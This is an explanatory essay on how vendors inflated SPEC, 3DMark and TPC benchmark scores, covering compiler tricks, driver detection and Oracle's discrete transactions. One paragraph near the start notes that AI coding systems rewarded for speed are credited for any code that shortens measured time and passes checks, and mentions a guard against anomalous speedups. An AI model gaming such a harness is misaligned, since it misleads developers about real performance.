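# Benchmark cheating by hardware and software vendors, and what it shows about rewarding measured speed

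## How speed benchmarks produce a score and why vendors game them

A benchmark is a fixed set of programs or tasks run on a computer system to measure its speed. Buyers and reviewers compare systems by their scores. Since the late 1980s, makers of compilers, databases, graphics cards, browsers, phones and processors have at times raised their scores by methods that did little or nothing for ordinary users. Some products detected the benchmark and behaved differently while it ran. Engineers tuned others so closely to the test that the gain appeared almost nowhere else. Vendors usually called this optimization, sometimes with some justification, since engineers have to tune a product against some workload to make it fast.

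The best-known processor benchmarks come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware vendors, software vendors and universities. Its current release, SPEC CPU 2026, contains 52 programs in four suites. Most began as real applications, such as a chess engine and a model of regional ocean currents. A benchmark of this kind specifies a workload, which is the work the system has to do, including the input data. It also needs a way to check the answers because, as SPEC points out, a program can run faster if its answers don't have to be correct. Finally, it needs run rules, the published conditions that a result must meet to count.

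SPEC advises buyers to test their own application on their own data if they can. Usually they can't, because they would have to isolate the part of the application that matters, remove anything confidential and get access to every system they are considering. The specification sheet is a poor substitute. Bitkom's *Product-neutral tendering of notebooks* (2025), a German industry association's guide for public purchasers, warns that a processor with a higher clock frequency does not necessarily deliver more computing power. So the buyer takes a score that someone else obtained with other programs and infers from it how her own will run. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Quake III, wrote in a post that appears in Shacknews' *The Carmack Speaks* that the purpose of benchmarking is to gauge how "a similar class of applications" will perform, not only the one application that testers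 happened to choose. If a vendor speeds up only that application, the score rises but the buyer can no longer infer from it how similar programs will run.

### From seconds to a score

SPEC compares each tested system with a reference machine, currently a server with an Ampere eMAG processor from 2019. For each program, its tools divide the reference machine's time by the tested system's time. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello, so a system that takes 2,956.313 seconds gets a ratio of 12.70. To guard against a lucky run, the tester either runs everything three times and the tools take the median, or runs everything twice and the tools take the slower result.

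The tools then combine the ratios by geometric mean, which means multiplying all n of them together and taking the nth root:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a suite has four programs, each of which took the reference machine 1,000 seconds. A new computer takes 500, 250, 250 and 125 seconds. Dividing the reference times by these times gives ratios of 2, 4, 4 and 8. Their product is 256, and the score is the fourth root of that, which is 4. Suppose the vendor then makes only the third program sixteen times faster. Its ratio rises from 4 to 64, the product rises to 4,096, and the score doubles to 8, though the other three programs take as long as they did before.

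If one of the n programs becomes s times faster, the product is multiplied by s, and taking the nth root multiplies the score by s^(1/n). In a suite of ten programs, doubling the speed of one raises the score by 7.2%, and a tenfold speedup raises it by 25.9%. An ordinary average would be far easier to distort. In the four-program example, it would have jumped from 4.5 to 19.5. But a given speedup raises the geometric mean by the same factor whichever program got faster and however fast it already was, so the vendor can pick the program that is easiest to speed up.

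A single compiler option can nearly double a program's measured speed. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) reports that the chess engine Stockfish took 196 seconds with ordinary settings and 105 seconds with an extra option that lets the compiler use every instruction the machine's processor supports. The program's ratio, which is the reference time of 1,260 seconds divided by the measured time, rises from 6.4 to 12.0. Stockfish is one of 14 programs in its suite, so this change alone would raise the overall score by about 4.6%. Nobody would call this cheating, because anyone who compiles Stockfish for their own machine can use the same option and get the same benefit.

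### Where the speed can come from

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor executes. Many different sequences of instructions will produce the same answers from the same source code, and some are much faster than others. Compiler engineers call the search for faster sequences optimization. SPEC distributes its programs as source code and lets the tester choose the compiler, so a SPEC score partly measures the compiler.

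Compiler optimization can invalidate a carelessly written benchmark even when nobody intends to cheat. SPEC gives the example of a test that runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing. A compiler may reasonably skip work that doesn't affect a program's output, so it may delete the loop and appear a billion times faster than a compiler that keeps it. SPEC's remedy is to have the benchmark print a result and validate it.

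A driver is the software through which programs operate a piece of hardware such as a graphics card. A game sends the driver drawing commands and small programs called shaders, which calculate things like the colour of each point on the screen. The driver translates both into the card's own instructions. The card's manufacturer normally writes the driver, so it can replace a game's shader with a faster one of its own without the game's author knowing.

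A chip's clock frequency is the number of steps it works through per second. Raising it makes a given chip faster but produces more heat and drains the battery sooner, so phones and laptops keep it below the maximum much of the time. A device that ran at full clock only during benchmarks would earn a score based on a speed its owner rarely got in normal use. Honest testing has a similar problem. Bitkom recommends, with good reason, measuring a notebook's speed under the maximum-performance power plan and its battery life in a battery-saving mode, but the notebook can't run in both modes at once.

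### From general tuning to recognising the test

Optimisations range from improvements that help nearly all programs, which raise no objection, through tuning for one popular program, to software that recognises a test and does less work than the test requires. Carmack described most of this range in May 2003, in remarks about drivers that rewrite shaders, which the French technology site Clubic printed in the original English. He thought a rewrite was generally acceptable if the new shader did exactly the same thing more efficiently, though he saw "a range of defensibility" among such rewrites. At one end were generic improvements in the order of instructions, which help almost everyone. At the other was exact matching of one application's shaders, which helps only that application and which he called "morally grungy, but not deeply evil". He considered it indefensible to rewrite a shader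 so that the picture changed, in circumstances nobody controlled.

He was stricter about names, writing in the Shacknews post that any automatic optimization that depends on a benchmark's name is wrong. His two verdicts are slightly inconsistent, since an exact match on a shader can identify a program about as surely as its file name does. Both kinds of matching are forms of signature detection, which means recognising a benchmark by its file name, code, checksum or another identifying mark and then behaving differently.

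An optimization can be judged by whether the system still does all the work and gets the same result, and by how many people benefit. Vendors' defences often depend on keeping these two questions separate. A driver's special path for a game that millions play helps those players even if it helps nothing else, while a special path for a program that exists only as a test benefits only the vendor, however correct the output. SPEC's run rules address the second question by forbidding the "benchmark special", an optimization tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independent real programs.

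### Measuring inflation by changing the test

An outsider usually cannot read a vendor's compiler or driver to see what it looks for. What the outsider can do is change the benchmark in a way that should not affect its speed, and run it again. This is a perturbation test. The tester might rename the program's file, or rearrange its code so that it computes the same things in a slightly different form. A product that relies on general optimization should score about the same as before. One that was looking for the old name or the old code will fail to find it, and will fall back to the speed it has on unfamiliar programs. The difference gives a measure of inflation, which is how much higher a score is than it would be if the product could not recognise the benchmark:

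inflation = original score / altered score − 1

Futuremark made a graphics test called 3DMark 03. Its *Audit Report* (2003) concluded that certain Nvidia drivers detected parts of the test, and Futuremark issued an altered version that the drivers could not identify. According to The Register (2003), the detection had improved results by as much as 24.1%.

The formula above always divides by the altered score, which gives a larger percentage than dividing by the original score. A score that is 24.1% too high falls by only 19.4% when the excess is removed, because the fall is a share of the larger number. Reports of benchmark cases confuse the two fairly often. GameSpot, for example, reported the 24.1% excess as a 24 percent drop in the Nvidia card's performance under the altered version.

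GameSpot also reported that a rival card from ATI lost less than 2% under the same alteration. This comparison makes the result convincing because, without it, Nvidia could have replied that the new version was simply a heavier test. A change as small as ATI's means little anyway. Bitkom tells purchasers to expect results to vary by 2 to 5% from run to run on the office benchmarks it recommends.

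A perturbation test detects only the kind of dependence it disturbs. Renaming a file will expose a driver that searches for the name, but not a compiler that looks for a particular loop. If a product recognises a benchmark in several ways and the tester defeats only one, the altered score is still too high and the formula understates the inflation. A large figure also doesn't show what the vendor intended, since a legitimate optimization can be fragile enough to break when the code around it changes.

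### Why a higher score pays

When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Intel, it noted that computer makers and consumers use industry-standard benchmarks to judge competing processors. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) lists damage to the credibility of benchmarks among the harms to consumers that the FTC alleged. SPEC acknowledges in its run rules that vendors widely use the results in their marketing.

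In public tenders, a benchmark score can decide whether a product is eligible. German and EU procurement law allows purchasers to name a brand only in exceptional cases, so they need a neutral way to specify how fast a notebook must be. Bitkom's guide provides minimum scores of 1,100 points on SYSmark 30, 5,600 on PCMark 10 or 1,400 on CrossMark. These tests are based on everyday tasks such as office work and photo editing. A notebook that scores 5,590 on PCMark 10 fails a tender that requires 5,600. Bitkom set the thresholds low enough for cheap machines and expects many devices to clear them easily, so the temptation to inflate scores is probably strongest for low-end notebooks. The purchaser may run the tests itself or ask bidders to submit their own results.

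Vendors often run the tests themselves. SPEC employs no independent auditor. It encourages peer review and requires that others can reproduce a result, but its rules explicitly assume that the tester is honest. Vendors also help write the tests. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Silber-Chaussumier lists AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA among the members of the committee she chairs, and argues that a fair benchmark benefits them more than a skewed one would. That is plausible for the members as a group, but each also gains when its own score rises, while all of them share the harm from a less trustworthy benchmark.

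The same pressure is also useful. A slide from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets database benchmarks, credits good benchmarks with accelerating progress, because engineers "do a great job once objective is measurable and repeatable". TPC's *Benefits and Liabilities* lists two abuses: "benchmarketing" and benchmark wars in which companies spend more on advertisements than on development.

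Developers of AI systems that write code have recently adopted a similar measure, the speed reward, which is a training or evaluation score that rises as the system's code runs faster. Like a SPEC ratio, it is typically baseline time divided by new time, provided that the code passes its correctness tests. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) uses this form for kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and gives incorrect code zero. Other designs cap the reward for speed. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles and 1.0 for correct output, then adds a speed term of 0.375 × (log₂ of the speedup)², capped at 1.5, which a kernel reaches when it is four times as fast as the baseline. As with SPEC, someone fixes the tasks in advance, and software credits whatever shortens the measured time and passes the checks, whether or not the code would be faster in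 real use. For an AI system, this software is the harness, which runs the candidate program, checks its output and times it. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a reward that guards against this problem by treating an anomalously large speedup as a failure.

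## Compilers tuned to single SPEC programs, 1989 to 1995

Before SPEC published its first suite in 1989, engineers often compared processors by running one small program. Curnow and Wichmann wrote Whetstone in 1976 to test floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). Reinhold Weicker of Siemens published Dhrystone in 1984 to test work on whole numbers and text. Both are synthetic benchmarks, which Weicker (1990) describes in *An overview of common benchmarks* as programs written solely for benchmarking that compute nothing useful. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* lists their weaknesses, including that they are small enough to fit in a processor's fastest memory and are prone to compiler tricks.

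Compilers badly distorted Dhrystone scores by deleting work that had no effect on the output. According to the textbook supplement *Synthetic Benchmarks*, optimizing compilers can easily discard 25% of the benchmark's code. Barber's *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited* reports that one machine executed 680 instructions on each pass through the program with only simple optimization, 461 once the compiler kept variables in the processor's registers, and 297 with every optimization switched on. If the average instruction took the same time throughout, the score rose by a factor of 2.3 on identical hardware. Vendors then divided such scores by 1,757, the score of a VAX 11/780 minicomputer with an old compiler, and advertised the result as "MIPS", or millions of instructions per second.

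Most of those optimizations also speed up real programs, but some helped almost nothing but Dhrystone, which spends an unusually large share of its time on text strings. *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance* (Weicker, 1989) put that share at 23% on one VAX and cited 34% for a newer MIPS processor. One of the strings is always 30 characters long. *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995), a series of posts by one of SPEC's founders, describes a compiler for Intel's i860 that padded this string to 32 bytes and copied it with four instructions. The resulting Dhrystone scores were 30 to 40% higher than Mashey would have expected. *Synthetic Benchmarks* describes a similar trick in another compiler and estimates that at least 99.7% of typical string copies could not have used it.

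Weicker thought a compiler could fairly take this shortcut when copying the string, because it can determine the string's length and position in memory. He ruled it out for Dhrystone's string comparison, where the compiler can't determine them. Code that took the shortcut there would work on Dhrystone but give wrong answers in other programs. SPEC's founders hoped to avoid these problems by using real programs, but two of the ten in the first suite, matrix300 and eqntott, turned out to be almost as vulnerable as Dhrystone.

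### matrix300 and cache blocking

matrix300 did nothing but multiply matrices, and according to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, it spent 99% of its time in a single line of code. SPEC had included it to exercise the computer's memory system.

To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program takes each row of A and each column of B, multiplies their matching entries, and adds up the products. If both matrices are 4×4, there are 16 answers that take four multiplications each, or 64 in total. A processor can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so it keeps recently used ones in a small, fast store called a cache. Suppose the cache holds 16 numbers and makes room for a new one by discarding the one that has gone unused longest. For simplicity, assume the answers go straight to main memory.

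The obvious program computes the answers one row at a time. Each row of answers needs four numbers from A and all 16 from B, which is more than the cache can hold. By the time the program starts the second row, the first column of B is no longer in the cache. The program must fetch it again, which pushes out the next column just before it is needed, and so on. It fetches 20 numbers for each of the four rows, or 80 in total.

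Blocking changes the order. The program fetches only the first two columns of B (eight numbers), which stay in the cache while it combines them with all four rows of A (another 16). That completes the left half of the answers. The program then does the same with the other two columns. Each half takes 24 fetches, so the total falls from 80 to 48. The program still does all 64 multiplications and gets the same answers.

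The reduction in fetches grows with the size of the matrix. The matrices in matrix300 were 300×300, so B alone took up 720,000 bytes, far more than the 128-kilobyte cache that Mashey recalled seeming huge when SPEC started. In the obvious order, the program fetches all of B 300 times, about 27 million fetches in all. If a compiler cuts the matrices into 30×30 blocks, the program can use each number 30 times per fetch, and the total falls to about 1.8 million.

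Kuck & Associates sold a tool, KAP, that rewrote programs in this way before the compiler processed them. Slater (1992), in *The Trouble with Benchmarks*, reported that it sped up matrix300 by up to tenfold. SPEC's reports from late 1991 include results for IBM's Powerstation 550 with an ordinary and an enhanced compiler. With the enhanced compiler, matrix300 ran more than nine times faster than with the ordinary one and reached 729.8 times the speed of the reference machine, a VAX-11/780. A second program made of numerical routines, nasa7, also ran faster. The tester used special compiler options for only these two programs. The speeds of the other eight hardly changed, and no program except matrix300 got much above 140 times the VAX's speed.

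A ninefold gain on one of ten programs multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), or 1.25, so matrix300 alone raised the overall score by about 25%. SPEC also published a separate score for the six floating-point programs, which the same gain raised by about 44%, since 9^(1/6) is 1.44. When SPEC removed matrix300 in January 1992, the floating-point score of IBM's fastest system fell from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one. Slater attributed the fall mainly to the loss of matrix300, though the new suite differed in other ways. IBM's press releases featured the old suite's overall score of 100.3. Slater praised Sun for quoting only the new suite for its latest workstation, but pointed out that Sun had never got as large a boost from matrix300 as its competitors.

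Some people called the optimization cheating. Barber, whose company sold compilers, replied that blocking allowed workstations to solve a wide class of numerical problems efficiently for the first time. He thought the critics had wrongly assumed that SPEC's score measured the machine alone, when it measured the machine and compiler together. He also tested the 20 programs of the 1992 suites and found that the best available optimization made them between 15% and 327% faster than simple optimization, so good compilers speed up real programs too. Mashey, who criticized other kinds of tuning much more harshly, agreed that the speedup on matrix300 came from a real improvement in compilers.

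They were right about the optimization, because blocked code performs the full computation and helps anyone who multiplies large matrices. A perturbation test would probably have found little wrong, since a compiler that can block a 300×300 multiplication can also block a 310×310 one. Inflation may therefore have been close to zero.

The score misled buyers anyway, because a tenth of it depended on one line of code. An engineer with large matrix problems could expect roughly the ninefold gain, while a programmer who mostly compiled C code would get nothing. The blocked matrix300 was also no longer a useful test, because it barely exercised the memory system. Barber suggested that vendors announcing a new machine should also run the old machine's compiled programs on it, unchanged, which would have shown buyers how much of an improvement depended on recompiling their software.

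### eqntott and the function cmppt()

SPEC kept eqntott, which converts logical equations into truth tables, in the 1992 suites. It is a real program of about 3,500 lines, but Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, reports that it spent between 79 and 85% of its time in one small function, cmppt(). SPEC knew this when it chose the program again, but thought no optimization would trivialize it. Doubling the speed of one program also now raised the score by 12% instead of 7%, because SPEC no longer published a combined score and the new integer score, SPECint92, averaged only six programs.

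cmppt() compares two lists of numbers, entry by entry, so that eqntott can sort them. It treats a 2 as if it were a 0. At the first difference it stops and returns 1 if the first list has the larger entry or −1 if it has the smaller one. If it finds no difference, it returns 0. Given the lists (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2), it finds that the first two entries match, reads the final 2 as a 0, and returns 1.

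Compiler engineers found several ways to speed this up. Some compilers added a shortcut for entries that were already equal, which is the usual case. Others fetched two or four entries with a single load, since each entry occupies only 16 bits and processors of the time could load 32 or 64 bits at once. Weicker considered this legitimate if the compiler did it correctly, but wrote that it "certainly benefits 023.eqntott more than most other programs".

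Andy Glew, an Intel engineer who believed he was the first person there to program the optimization, defended it in a November 1995 post, *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers*. He argued that many programs process lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and would benefit as compilers improved. He also said that Digital had done the same thing earlier for its Alpha processor, and that some of the older tricks Intel's compiler used on eqntott were "a lot dirtier". When a critic asked whether the optimization would make Microsoft Word faster, he admitted that it probably wouldn't, at least not right away.

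Mashey had no objection to a compiler that applied this optimization to programs in general. But everything he had seen suggested that compilers were using "very precise recognizers" for eqntott. Cliff Click, who was arguing with him, conceded this, explaining that the general optimization was hard to do safely, so compilers applied it only to code that closely matched eqntott's. Glew was therefore mostly defending what the optimization could become, while Mashey was complaining about the compilers that vendors were using to produce scores in 1995.

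Outsiders had trouble proving such a complaint. SPEC's rules already banned software designed specifically for its benchmarks, but Weicker pointed out that a generally useful optimization can also produce an unusually high score on one program and suspiciously polished machine code, so neither proves a violation. He proposed asking whether the optimization produces correct code for every program and whether it also speeds up programs similar to the benchmark. To find out, a tester compiles a slightly altered version of the benchmark and compares the resulting code with the original's. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a compiler-testing company, had recently published several such variants of eqntott.

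The test requires only a very small change to the original cmppt(), which returns 1, 0 or −1. Suppose the tester replaces the 1 with a 2. A sorting routine normally uses only the sign of the result, so it will sort the lists exactly as before. The function also does the same amount of work, so a compiler with a general optimization should produce code that is just as fast and correctly returns 2.

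A compiler that matches only an exact copy of cmppt() won't recognise the altered version, and the speed gain will disappear. A compiler with a looser pattern may still recognise the function and substitute the fast code its engineers prepared for eqntott, which returns 1 where the altered function should return 2. The sort will still work, but any program that checks for a 2 will go wrong. The perturbation tests in the previous section checked only for a drop in speed, but this one can also expose wrong answers.

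*EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited* (Glaeser, January 1996) announced two more tests, both meant to catch compiled code that gave wrong answers. One used a wider range of input values than eqntott does, to catch compilers that assumed the benchmark's range. The other moved the lists to different positions in memory. Some processors can load 32 bits at once only from an address divisible by four, and a list of 16-bit numbers can start halfway between two such addresses. A compiler that combined pairs of 16-bit loads without allowing for this would produce code that failed.

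### Intel's withdrawn scores

By then Intel had admitted to an error of this kind. On 5 January 1996 it announced that a bug in a test version of its compiler had overstated SPECint92 scores by about 10% (Intel 1996). The error affected scores published since September 1995 for Pentium processors of 100 MHz or more, and all scores for the Pentium Pro, which had come out in November. An Intel executive said the company was "embarrassed and truly sorry for this oversight", and Intel promised corrected figures within ten days.

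Motorola, a competitor, had found the bug. Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, wrote that Motorola became suspicious of Intel's eqntott score and that Intel cooperated by handing over its compiled programs. Intel's compiler searched for code sequences specific to eqntott and replaced them with hand-optimized ones. The replacement code left out operations the program needed. It passed SPEC's check because it still produced the right answers on SPEC's input data, but it could have failed on other data. Click explained that a wrongly optimized version could leave the loop too early and still get the same result.

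Most of the gain seems to have come from the bug. Intel said that using the test compiler on eqntott had raised SPECint92 by 15 to 18%. Since SPECint92 averages six programs, that means eqntott ran 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. If the bug inflated the score by 10%, a correct version of the optimization would have raised it by only about 5 to 7%.

Intel apologised for the bug but not for the optimization. It said it had included some of its eqntott optimizations to allow a fair comparison with vendors already using them. That reasonably explains why a single company would find it hard to stop using such optimizations, and it fits Glew's account of Digital. But Intel also acknowledged that the optimization helped eqntott far more than it had expected, and it had urged customers to switch to SPEC's new 1995 suites, which left eqntott out.

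Mashey ranked benchmark tuning from sensible to dishonest. At the sensible end, engineers use a benchmark to find weaknesses in a compiler and fix them for everyone. He placed the eqntott optimization further along, among those that make little sense outside the benchmark they target. He considered one Fortran compiler worse still. It searched each program for "DONGARRA", the surname of the Linpack benchmark's author, and produced perfect code if the name appeared. At the dishonest end, he put targeted optimizations that generate wrong code but happen to pass the benchmark. By Microprocessor Report's account, Intel's replacement code belongs in this last group, although the newsletter thought the error was inadvertent.

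Microprocessor Report also stated that benchmark-specific optimizations were legal under SPEC's rules and widely used. This is hard to reconcile with the ban that Weicker quoted. The most likely explanation is that SPEC rarely enforced the ban, since Weicker wrote that members disagreed about whether SPEC should judge particular optimizations at all. According to Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996), the newsletter's editor, Linley Gwennap, hoped the episode would lead to third-party testing.

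### Dropping programs, replacing suites and separating base from peak

SPEC's simplest response was to remove the programs, matrix300 in 1992 and eqntott in 1995. Weicker wrote that SPEC might have dropped eqntott sooner if the new suites had not been on the way. SPEC had concluded that a program that spends most of its time in one small section of code makes a bad benchmark, however useful it is otherwise. Weicker acknowledged that many real programs have such hot spots. A suite that leaves them out is harder to game but represents those programs less well.

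SPEC also replaced whole suites every few years. Reilly (1995), in *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, gave several reasons, including that some of the 1992 programs now finished in under a minute, too quickly to measure precisely. He also described the suite as a moving target. Engineers who know that a benchmark will soon be replaced have less reason to tune for it alone and more reason to make improvements that carry over to the next one. But buyers can't compare scores across suites, and Slater complained in 1992 that vendors preferred to quote the old suite because its numbers were bigger.

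With the 1995 suites, SPEC (1994) also tightened its rules. An optimization now had to produce correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than any one SPEC benchmark or suite. SPEC could ask a vendor to withdraw or generalize an optimization that failed this test. It could also remove a compromised benchmark partway through a suite's life and rename the score, so that nobody would confuse the old results with the new.

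SPEC began distinguishing base from peak results because of a different complaint, that vendors were choosing a long and obscure list of compiler options for each program. Few customers would do the same with their own software. Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had adopted parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal to require a second, more restricted "baseline" result beside every fully tuned one. SPEC described the baseline rules as an attempt to limit "esoteric compiler technology".

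SPEC then weakened the plan, requiring vendors to make baseline results available but not to publish them alongside their other results. At the end of 1994, a newsletter quoted by Tech Monitor looked for vendors that had included baseline results in their press releases since July and found none. A vendor that published its lower baseline result would have looked slower than competitors that left theirs out.

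The 1995 suites made the baseline score compulsory and the peak score optional. For the baseline, the tester had to compile all the programs in each language with the same compiler and the same options. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* set a limit of four optimization options, which it called a "known arbitrary cut-off". The run rules also banned options that make the compiler assume something about a program that it can't determine from the code, since a false assumption can make the program crash or give wrong answers. For the peak score, the tester could still choose different options for each program. SPEC still publishes both kinds of score today.

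Under these rules, IBM could not have used special options for matrix300 and nasa7 in a base score unless it had used them for every other Fortran program in the suite. A base score offers less protection against what happened with eqntott. If a compiler recognises a benchmark's code without a special option, the gain appears in both the base and peak scores, so comparing the two scores would not expose it. To catch that, SPEC still needed someone to examine the compiled code, as Motorola had done with Intel's.

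## Oracle's discrete transactions and the database council's ban on benchmark specials

Database vendors had their own dispute over benchmark tuning in the early 1990s, about an Oracle feature that critics said almost nobody could use outside a benchmark. The critics couldn't attack it as Motorola later attacked Intel's eqntott code, because the feature gave correct results and Oracle described it in its manual.

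### The bank transaction in TPC-A and TPC-B

A database transaction is a group of changes that must either all take effect or have no effect, a guarantee called atomicity. If a customer withdraws $50, the bank has to lower the account's balance and record the withdrawal, and a crash between the two steps must not leave only one done. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests for atomicity and three other guarantees. Consistency means totals that should agree still do. Isolation means transactions running at the same time give the same result as if they had run one after another. Durability means a completed transaction survives a crash or a failed disk.

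In the mid-1980s, vendors advertised transaction speeds from loosely defined tests and often left out the requirements that slowed their systems down. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts how the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988. The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989.

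TPC-A repeats one small bank transaction. The program adds an amount, which may be negative, to the balances of one account, one teller and one branch. It then adds a line to a history table and returns the new account balance to the teller's terminal. The score is the number of transactions per second (tpsA), provided that 90% of them finish within two seconds. The vendor must also publish the system's cost per tpsA, including ten terminals for each transaction per second. When Silicon Graphics (1994) reported 2,049.71 tpsA for a server running Oracle7, the total cost of $11.1 million included $3.9 million for 20,840 terminals.

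TPC-B, which followed in August 1990, used the same transaction without the terminals and the network. Its supporters wanted a test of the database server alone, while its opponents expected it to produce artificially high speeds at artificially low prices.

### What a discrete transaction left out

Oracle announced version 7 of its database in June 1992 and immediately began publishing TPC results for it, starting with 107.28 tpsA on a Sun server, according to *Oracle7/Sun TPC-A Benchmark results* (1992). The new version offered an option called the discrete transaction.

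Suppose an account holds $500 and a transaction withdraws $50. In an ordinary Oracle transaction, the database changes the balance in memory immediately. It also records redo information, which lets it repeat the change after a crash, and undo information, which lets it restore the $500 if the program cancels the transaction. The database also uses the undo information to answer other people's queries. If an accountant started adding up every balance in the bank just before the withdrawal, the database shows her $500 for this account, so that all the balances in her total are from the same moment.

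A discrete transaction sets the change aside until the program commits, or declares the transaction finished. Only then does the database write the redo information to its log and change the balance to $450. Since nothing changes before that point, the program can cancel without undo information, and the database saves the work of producing it. But when the accountant's query reaches this account, the balance has changed since the query began. Without undo information, the database can't reconstruct the $500, so the query stops with the error "snapshot too old".

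The option also heavily restricted programmers. Charles Levine, of the rival computer maker Tandem, listed eight limitations in an August 1992 post, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"*, quoting Oracle's manual at length. A discrete transaction can't see its own changes, because they are still on hold. It can't change the same block twice. A block is a unit of storage that can hold several records, so the programmer has to know how the database has arranged its records on disk. A discrete transaction also can't add a department and then an employee of that department, because the database would reject an employee whose department did not yet exist.

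Almost none of these problems affect TPC-A. Its transaction changes one record in each of three tables and adds one to a fourth, and no long queries run at the same time. The only difficulty is that the transaction must return the new balance, which a discrete transaction can't read. The program that Silicon Graphics published worked around this with a trigger, a routine that the database runs whenever an account changes. The trigger copied the new balance into a variable. If a discrete transaction failed, the program repeated it as an ordinary one.

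Rivals doubted that real applications were so simple. Hal Berenson worked for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold a competing database called Rdb. Years later, in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, a post on his blog hal2020, he recalled that DEC could not think of any real application for the option. In a March 1994 post that Green (1994) quoted and answered, the database analyst Richard Finkelstein wrote that he had never come across anyone who used it. He also claimed, wrongly, that discrete transactions do no logging. They write redo information to the log, and when Silicon Graphics cut the power to its server during a test, the database recovered every completed transaction.

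### How much of the gain came from the option

Levine reported that the TPC-B score of a DEC VAX 6000-560 had slightly more than doubled, from 153 transactions per second with Oracle version 6 to 315 with version 7. He did not credit the whole increase to discrete transactions. Some of it probably came from internal improvements in Oracle. The benchmark program had also switched from finding accounts with an index to finding them by hashing, which calculates a record's location from its account number.

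A simple experiment could have separated these causes. Oracle7 had a setting that made the database ignore requests for discrete transactions and run ordinary ones instead. Running the benchmark on the same machine with the setting on and then off would have shown how much discrete transactions contributed, but Levine gave no figures from such a test.

The perturbation tests that exposed cheating in graphics drivers and compilers would have found nothing here, because Oracle7 did not detect the benchmark. The benchmark program explicitly enabled discrete transactions, as any customer's program could. Critics disputed whether customers had any reason to use them.

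### Standish's charge and Oracle's defence

The dispute became public in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, published the report *The Foul Flag Flies For Oracle*. According to Tech Monitor, Standish argued that discrete transactions kept just enough of Oracle's integrity features to run TPC-A, and that very few users, if any, could build real applications with them. It concluded that Oracle had created the option solely for the benchmark. The criticism also covered IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC, which had published results for their own computers using Oracle7 with the option. The option helped DEC sell hardware but hurt its own database.

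Oracle sued Standish for defamation. It said that it had followed the TPC's rules and that the option suited customers who specialised in transaction processing. Tech Monitor also reported a rumour that Tandem was financing Standish. If true, that would be a reason to doubt Standish's motives, but Oracle's own manual described the restrictions Standish complained about.

Oracle was right that it had not broken the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley, the TPC's chief operating officer, later granted that the company had "some justification" for saying it had followed the rules to the letter. Berenson (1993), in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, wrote that several parties had searched hard for a violation and that their only challenge had failed.

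Although the option angered him, Berenson thought a ban would be hard to write, because specials are "in the eye of the beholder". Rdb also had tuning features that helped only with heavy updating, and he did not consider those benchmark specials. He asked how many customers would have to use a feature to prove it was genuine: one, two, or ten. He suspected that people objected to discrete transactions largely because they were so unlike the rest of Oracle, whose customers were used to running long queries alongside updates.

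One alternative was for the TPC to supply the exact program, so that no vendor could use special features. Shaw (1993), a database user who replied to Berenson, wanted this so he could compare products on equal terms. Berenson objected that customers do use non-standard features, so a test without them might be "just another useless data point". A fixed program would also exclude systems that don't use the standard database language, whereas the TPC specified only what the transaction had to do.

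Devine (1992) had replied to Levine that he thought Oracle had broken the spirit of the rules but probably not the letter. He thought the idea might be worth developing into a more general "lite" transaction, which would skip some locking or logging when that was safe and might speed up real applications by more than 10%. Like Glew when he defended the eqntott optimization, Devine was arguing for something the vendor had not yet built.

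Berenson proposed retiring the benchmarks. He credited TPC-A and TPC-B with a roughly tenfold improvement since 1987 in areas such as simple query processing and crash recovery, which had helped nearly every customer. But he thought that by 1993 vendors had learned to tune for the tests so well that customers would gain little more. He recommended TPC-C, a 1992 benchmark that has five kinds of transaction instead of one and mixes updates with queries. The TPC dropped TPC-B in June 1995 and, according to Raab's *TPC-C*, dropped TPC-A that December.

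### The ban and its eight questions

By then the TPC had also changed its rules, partly because DEC pushed for the change. In September 1993 the TPC passed clause 0.2, which prohibits benchmark specials and took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. SPEC later wrote its own test for the same idea.

The TPC-C specification, TPC (2010), contains a later version of the clause. Whatever a vendor tests must be generally available, relevant to the market segment that the benchmark represents, and something that a significant number of users in that segment "would plausibly implement". New technology is welcome if it meets these conditions. The clause prohibits anything whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results and that has no corresponding real-world use. It covers prices as well as products, which matters because some vendors had produced special, very cheap terminals to improve their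 cost per transaction.

To decide whether something is a benchmark special, the TPC considers eight questions. It never ruled on discrete transactions, but the evidence from 1992 to 1994 suggests how they would have fared:

| Question in the clause | Discrete transactions |
|---|---|
| Is it generally available, documented and supported? | Yes, Oracle7 included it and the manual explained it |
| Do restrictions limit its use beyond TPC benchmarks? | Yes, severely |
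| Does it fit poorly into the larger product? | Yes, it could make other users' queries fail |
| Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark? | Probably, since TPC-A has no long queries |
| Does the vendor discourage its use? | No, though the manual listed many limits |
| Does it require uncommon sophistication? | Yes, the manual recommended it for "sophisticated users" |
| Is the pricing unusual? | Critics did not raise this |
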